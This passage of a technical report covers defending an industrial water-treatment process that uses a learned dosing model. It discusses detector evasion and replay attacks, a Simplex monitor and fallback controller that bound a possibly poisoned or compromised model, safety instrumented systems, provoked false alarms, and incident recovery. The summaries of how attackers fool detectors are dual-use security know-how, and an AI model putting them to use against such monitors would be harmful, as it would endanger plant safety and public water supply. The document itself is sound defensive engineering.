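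The watermark's nudges also make control slightly worse. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that engineers can calculate this loss precisely for linear systems, but that the methods do not extend easily to nonlinear ones. *DynaMark* (2025), designed for machine-tool controllers, limits the loss by varying the watermark's strength with operating conditions and the detector's confidence.

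A watermark fails if the attacker can read the commands and predict the plant's response. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates such an attacker on a water fluoridation process. The attacker learns a model of the process and falsifies the commands and the readings together. The simulated plant did not use a watermark. The paper compares CUSUM with PASAD, a detector that looks for changes in the structure of a signal. PASAD was more reliable, especially when the model was inaccurate or the sensors were noisy.

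A watermark also protects only instruments whose readings respond to the plant's commands. The plant's pumps do not affect how muddy the river is, so a watermark could not expose a replayed river reading.

### Random checks, adversarial training and mixed detectors

Secrecy and randomness make the attacker's planning harder. Switching at random between several detectors can help a plant, but only if the detectors differ substantially. Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector with the same design and data, and 18 of the 23 successful attacks in their first experiment also got past it. With the larger set of signals, 15 of 27 got past it. Chebolu and colleagues gave the attacker imitation models of the same design, some trained on only a tenth of the data, and the attacks kept between 37% and 100% of their effect.

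Random hand samples do not have this weakness. If a technician samples the river at a random time in each eight-hour shift, a two-hour attack within the shift has a 25% chance of overlapping with the sample. An attacker who knows a fixed sampling time can avoid it. Hand sampling takes up the technician's time, and a short attack will usually go unnoticed.

Evidence on adversarial training is mixed. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, training on physically possible attacks recovered part of the lost recall. Jia and colleagues found that adversarial training helped little unless the attacker made large changes. Erba and colleagues argue that it does not apply to detectors trained only on normal data, which have no attack examples to learn from. A plant that tries adversarial training has to generate attacks for its own process and can expect little protection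 against other kinds of attack.

Different kinds of detectors can catch attacks that the others miss. In the power grid comparison, one attack got past a conventional residual test 95.8% of the time but past the learned detectors only 11.7% of the time. Running both would have caught most of those attempts, though Jia and colleagues showed that a single attack can fool both kinds. Keeping both within the same alarm budget also means raising each detector's threshold, which gives an attacker who can fool both more room.

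## What the plant does after a detector fires

An alarm protects the plant only if a person or a program responds to it. Most alarms from a security detector are false, so the plant should judge each response by the harm it does during a false alarm as well as by what it prevents during an attack.

| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | Weakness if the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Almost none | The bad reading still reaches the model |
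| Warn the operator | Minutes of attention, sometimes half an hour | The operator may be busy or may ignore it |
| Reject the reading | The model loses a good input, perhaps in a storm | Other false readings may still get through |
| Hold the last good value | The model works from an old reading while the river changes | The last "good" value may already be false |
| Use an estimated value | The estimate may be wrong in unusual conditions, which also set off the detector | The attacker may control the sensors behind the estimate |
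| Drop the model's advice | More work for the operator and a slightly worse dose | The operator needs another way to measure the water |
| Switch to a fallback controller | Less efficient running and perhaps a disturbance at the switch | The fallback controller needs sound readings too |
| Shut down | Lost production or water supply, and the risks of restarting | The valves and pumps still have to obey |

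A response is worth making automatic if it prevents more harm, on average, than it causes. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm prevented and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm, the condition is:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose one alarm in 100 is real. If dropping the model's advice costs €50 in extra work, it has to prevent about €5,000 of harm in the one real case to be worthwhile. A shutdown that costs €20,000 has to prevent nearly €2 million. But if a hand sample of the water raises the chance of a real attack to one in two, the same shutdown is worthwhile if it prevents more than €20,000 of harm. Plants should therefore start with mild responses and move to stronger ones as evidence arrives.

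Held and estimated values need labels and time limits. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a component should report an unknown or degraded status when its assumptions fail, rather than silently pass on a doubtful value. At the works, the software could hold a cloudiness reading for five minutes, mark it as old, and then withdraw the recommendation.

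Engineers also need to know whether the model can write to control systems, because removing its advice from the screen does not stop it from writing to a PLC. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. Michael Hoffman, the survey report's author, recommends checks between the AI and the controller that reject values outside equipment limits and cap how fast a value can change. A person should also approve any safety-related change.

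### A true alarm and a false one

The reading at 14:00:30, with high flow and clear water, could come from a falsified probe or from an upstream dam releasing clean water. Suppose it has rained in both cases, so the weather does not help tell them apart, and the plant is treating 500 cubic metres of water an hour with 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre.

| Time | True alarm: the river is muddy | False alarm: the river is clear |
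|---|---|---|
| 14:00:30 | The software withholds the model's advice of 22 and displays the two readings that clash. The pump stays at 30. | The same |
| 14:03 | The operator sends a technician to the river. | The same |
| 14:05 | The operator assumes the worse case, muddy water, and sets the dose to 45 from a printed table. | The same |
| 14:20 | The sample measures 80 units and the probe shows 6. | The sample and the probe both show 6. |
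| 14:23 | The operator keeps the dose at 45 and marks the probe as untrusted. | The operator lowers the dose to 24, the table's figure for clear water. |
| 14:35 | An engineer finds 80 in the PLC's record and 6 on the model's server, and disconnects the server. | The dam's staff confirm the release by phone. |
| 15:00 | The works runs on the printed table and hourly samples, and staff open an incident. | The operator records a false alarm with the sample result. The model stays off until the flow falls. |

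The false alarm wastes about 3 kilograms of coagulant, because the pump runs 21 milligrams per litre too high for 18 minutes. When the alarm is real, about 38 cubic metres of water get two-thirds of the dose they need before the operator acts. Following the model would have given every litre about half the dose it needed.

The operator takes the same first steps in both cases because nobody can tell an attack from a false alarm until the sample arrives. If the alarm came at night and nobody could take a sample for five hours, the false alarm would waste about 50 kilograms. Even in the false alarm, the detector correctly flagged the water as unfamiliar. The model has never been trained on clear floods, so leaving it off for the afternoon is sensible.

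### Handing control to a simpler controller

If the plant drops the dosing model's advice, the operator is still in charge. A model that sets valves itself needs a replacement that can take over at once, such as Liveline's standby PID controller. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, a form of run-time assurance.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a version on F-16 fighter jets. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The software predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up. It overrode a human pilot in this case, but the same design works with a learned model.

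Simplex combines a high-performance model, a simple fallback controller that engineers have proven in advance, and a monitor that decides which of the two drives the equipment. The monitor's decision depends on the difference between admissible and recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out. An admissible state is within every safety limit. A recoverable state is one from which the fallback controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. A car travelling at 160 kilometres an hour towards a wall half a metre away is in an admissible state because it has not hit the wall, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time.

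Suppose a model controls the inlet valve of a tank that overflows at 3 metres. At full flow the level rises 2 metres an hour, and the valve takes three minutes to close. Water entering as it closes adds about 5 centimetres, so levels above 2.95 metres are not recoverable. The level can rise another 1.7 centimetres between the monitor's 30-second checks, and the sensor may be wrong by 1 centimetre. The monitor should therefore switch at a reading of about 2.92 metres.

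In general, let *x* be the current state, *F*(*x*, *u*) the state that follows if the plant applies command *u*, and *R* the set of recoverable states. The monitor applies this rule at every step:

command = model's command, if *F*(*x*, model's command) is in *R*

command = fallback controller's command, otherwise

The fallback controller runs all the time, but its output is normally not used. If it is a PID controller, the errors it accumulates while the model controls the plant can make it jump to an extreme setting when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by continually resetting the accumulated term so that the two outputs match. For example, if the model has a pump at 62% and the PID controller's response to the present error is 5%, its accumulated term is set to 57%. At the switch, the pump stays at 62% and then moves gradually. If engineers slow that movement to protect the equipment,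 they have to recalculate the recoverable states, because a slower response can recover the plant from fewer states.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the model. If it did so as soon as the tank fell below 2.92 metres, the model could fill the tank again and the valve would swing back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched designs, which stay with the fallback controller until a separate condition holds. For the tank, that condition could be a level below 2.5 metres for ten minutes and an operator's approval.

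### When the safety argument holds

If the tank is in a recoverable state and the monitor accepts the model's command, the next state is also recoverable, because the monitor checked that it would be. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback controller keeps the tank in a recoverable state. A tank that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one.

This method makes no assumption about the model, which could be poisoned, swapped or badly trained. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes, which suits a plant that retrains every month. They also warn that the method should not fully replace confidence in the main controller.

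The argument assumes that the readings are correct to within the margin, that the formula for the next state matches how the real tank behaves, and that the valve responds to commands. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the fallback controller and the monitor must also run correctly, since the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The fallback controller and monitor should therefore run on the PLC or another separate device, where an intruder on the model's server cannot reach them.

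Many plants have an old controller that works well but that nobody has proven safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the proof. In such designs, the monitor simulates the fallback controller's plan before it accepts each new command. If no new plan passes, the system follows the last one that did. The method needs an accurate simulation of the process, which may be as hard to get as a proof.

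### When both controllers trust the same sensor

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the usual design, in which the main and fallback controllers receive the same sensor data. If an intruder freezes the tank's level reading at 2 metres, the monitor calculates that the tank is far from its limit and leaves the model in charge. Even if a detector forces a switch to the fallback controller, that controller receives the same frozen reading and keeps filling the tank. At full flow, the tank overflows half an hour after the reading freezes.

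Adding a copy of the same sensor helps only against random failures. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate sensors can still share faults, and that using different sensing methods reduces these shared faults. A float switch at 2.9 metres, wired directly to the inlet valve, would stop the overflow regardless of the level reading.

The guarantees a controller can still make depend on how many sensors the attacker controls. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who knows everything about the plant and can set a fixed number of sensors to any value. With three independent level sensors, the controller can reject one false reading because the other two agree. If there are only two sensors and one may be false, the controller can only narrow the level down to two candidates.

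When two sensors disagree and the controller cannot tell which is right, it may still be able to act safely if one command is safe for both readings. Suppose the sensors show 0.6 and 2.9 metres, and the tank must stay between 0.5 and 3. Filling could cause an overflow and draining could run the tank dry, but matching the inflow to the outflow keeps the level where it is, whichever reading is true. This works only if the controller can trust the flow meters. If the tank has only one level sensor and the attacker controls it, the level could be anything, and the controller has no basis for a safe choice. Tan and colleagues prove when such a command exists for linear systems, and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear ones. Both guarantees need an accurate model of the process and a limit on how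 many sensors the attacker controls.

### Safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. At the works, a separate clarity meter on the outlet could trigger a valve to close when the treated water is too cloudy, whatever the model, the PLC or the operator has done.

Keeping the safety system separate from the model means that a single fault or intruder cannot disable both the control and the protection. It also lets the plant retrain the model as often as every month without touching the safety system, which engineers should change rarely and test fully each time. The safety system may send data to the model, but the model and its detector should have no way to write to the safety system, bypass it or change its limits.

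Detectors also fall far short of the reliability required of safety functions. The standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A SIL 2 function that acts only rarely must fail less than once in every 100 times it is needed. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 independent tests without a failure. The detectors tested on clean SWaT data missed far more than one attack sample in 100.

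The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety functions. The dosing model belongs in the category for AI that has no effect on a safety function because engineers have separated the two. The report describes methods and sets no requirements. Work on a more formal specification, TS 22440, was under way in 2025.

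A separate safety system can still be attacked. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malware called Triton on its safety controllers. The controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, which led staff to discover the intrusion. A plant should protect its safety controllers' programming connections and investigate every unexplained shutdown as a possible attack.

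### Provoking false alarms on purpose

An intruder who cannot fake a believable reading can still send an obviously false one to trigger the detector, so that the plant's own response causes the damage.

If the works' software rejects strange readings and holds the last good one, an attacker can send a false cloudiness reading of 900 just before a storm. The software then holds the previous value of 6 while the river turns muddy, so the model underdoses. The five-minute limit on held values keeps this attack short.

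Forcing a switch to the fallback controller can also help an attacker. If that controller relies on three sensors and the model on 40, an intruder who controls one of the three would prefer the plant to run on the fallback controller. Engineers should test the fallback controller on falsified readings as thoroughly as they test the model. If a single probe can trigger a shutdown, anyone who can reach that probe can cut off the water supply. An automatic shutdown based on a statistical detector should therefore need agreement from a second instrument on a different PLC. This rule should not apply to the safety instrumented system, which must act on its own limits.

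Plants may want to limit how often control switches to the fallback controller and back. After the third switch in a day, the software should stay with the fallback controller until a person approves the return. If it ignored further alarms, an attacker could trigger three harmless alarms to use up the limit and then attack.

An attacker may also target the staff, who could disable a detector after a week of provoked alarms. Hobbs and colleagues cite an F-16 pilot who thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn off the collision-avoidance system. Its designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Repeated alarms with no apparent cause are a reason to check for an intruder.

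### What the operator can do

An operator can deal with an alarm only if the process leaves enough time. The storm alarm took 20 minutes to diagnose with a technician on site. A tank that takes half an hour to overflow leaves a person time to act. But a process that an attacker can damage in a few minutes, like the acid dosing that Urbina and colleagues tested, needs an automatic response.

Good explanations could shorten diagnosis. Koistinen and colleagues note that operators need explanations they can act on, and that many explanation tools are slow or unstable on data that changes over time. Some researchers measure whether an explanation matches the detector's calculation, but an explanation can pass that test and still identify the wrong instrument.

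*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) used recorded attacks to test methods that identify the sensor or actuator behind an alarm. The methods did worse than earlier studies had suggested. They were inaccurate when a detector fired right at the start of an attack or long afterwards, as detectors often do, and they did poorly on equipment that is only on or off. Combining several methods improved the results.

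Language models can explain an alarm in words, but there is little evidence on how often their explanations are right. Kampourakis and colleagues judged their model's explanations only by reading them and gave no accuracy figure. But the model cites the numbered rules that failed, so an operator can check them directly. The most useful message for the storm alarm would probably not need a language model: "High flow with clear water. Not seen in three years of records. Sample the river."

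CISA warns that false alarms can also distract operators and lead to further human error.

Someone also has to be able to run the plant without the model. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of industrial security, in which only 15% of 696 practitioners said their critical processes could fully sustain safe manual production for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said their processes could partly do this, and 40% did not know. All the security chiefs in a smaller SANS sample expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of office IT.

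The two groups answered different questions. The practitioners considered losing their central control systems, which is much harder to handle than losing one model's advice, so the works may do better than the 15% suggests when it drops only the dosing model. But the survey's question applies if an intruder also reaches the SCADA servers. By early August 2026, attackers had reached controllers at water systems in at least seven US states, and operators lost monitoring or control, according to Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall, but does it know about the elevator?* (2026).

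Practice is the obvious remedy. The organisations in the smaller sample required plant managers and frontline staff in only 58% of their industrial security exercises, but office IT security staff in 83%. Jason Christopher, the survey's author, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026), "What happens after the alarm comes down to rehearsal". The works could run one shift a month without the dosing model to keep up the operators' skills. This would also add doses to the historian that the model did not influence, which would help later retraining.

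### Preserving evidence

CISA advises operators to cover attacks on AI systems and failures of those systems in their incident response and safety plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI. The first step is to make the process safe. At the works, this means dosing from the printed table and checking the treated water by hand.

Next, staff should save the evidence before they repair anything. Restarting the model's server would erase its memory, which may hold the intruder's tools, open connections and the model that was actually running. The engineers should disconnect the server from the network but leave it switched on, then copy its memory and disk. They should hash the copies, store them offline, and write down who did what and when.

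They also need the PLC programs, firewall and login records, detector scores, and the historian's data for the period. Some devices overwrite their logs within days, so staff should copy those first. Staff should also keep the river sample and leave the suspect probe uncleaned, because cleaning it would remove any evidence that dirt caused the reading. If operators have practised dosing by hand, they can run the plant without the server while investigators examine it. If the plant cannot run without the server, staff will be under pressure to wipe it and restart.

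### Restoring a known good model

The engineers first check whether the running model still matches its signature, and then whether its training data was sound.

Suppose the logs show that an intruder first logged in on 12 March. Version 6 finished training in February, so it is safe from that intruder's changes to the data. Version 7 finished on 1 April, but if the plant holds new data back for 30 days, its training set ends on 2 March and it is also usable. The intruder may have logged in before the first recorded login, so the engineers should look for earlier signs before relying on the ten-day margin. They also need to confirm that the intruder did not alter older records in the historian.

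Staff should install the chosen model version from an offline copy onto a rebuilt machine with new passwords and keys. They should also check the PLC programs and alarm thresholds against approved copies, because a clean model is little use if the intruder has raised the maximum dose.

Restoring from backups often goes worse than expected. Shankar Somasundaram, who runs the device-inventory company Asimily, says in Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring faster than it can be replaced* (2026) that some plants restore a controller after the engineer who configured it has left, so nobody can confirm that the restored settings are right. Some recoveries have run months over schedule. Hoffman reports that in SANS's 2025 survey, almost 20% of incidents took more than a month to fix. In the 2026 survey, 46% of organisations that test their recovery plans every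 year and include industrial systems in them expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Those restoration times are the organisations' own estimates. A plant could measure its own by running a restoration drill on a spare controller.

### Deciding when to trust the model again

Before turning the model back on, the operators need evidence from the logs, the rebuilt machines and the closed entry route that the intruder is gone. It is not enough that the alarms have stopped, since a stealthy attacker triggers none.

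Before restoring the model, the process engineer at the works could require that the cause is known, that the probe has been calibrated and agrees with hand samples, and that the model responds correctly when engineers replay the incident's readings. The restored model would then go through shadow mode and limited release again, with its doses held close to the printed table. Data from the incident should stay out of training until someone has reviewed it, but the falsified readings should be added to the library of test attacks.

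If the investigators never find the cause, the works could keep the model as an adviser, with tighter dose limits and a daily river sample, but should not let it write setpoints. If the sensors also remain in doubt, the model should stay off. The operator can dose from the table for as long as the works can staff the hand sampling.
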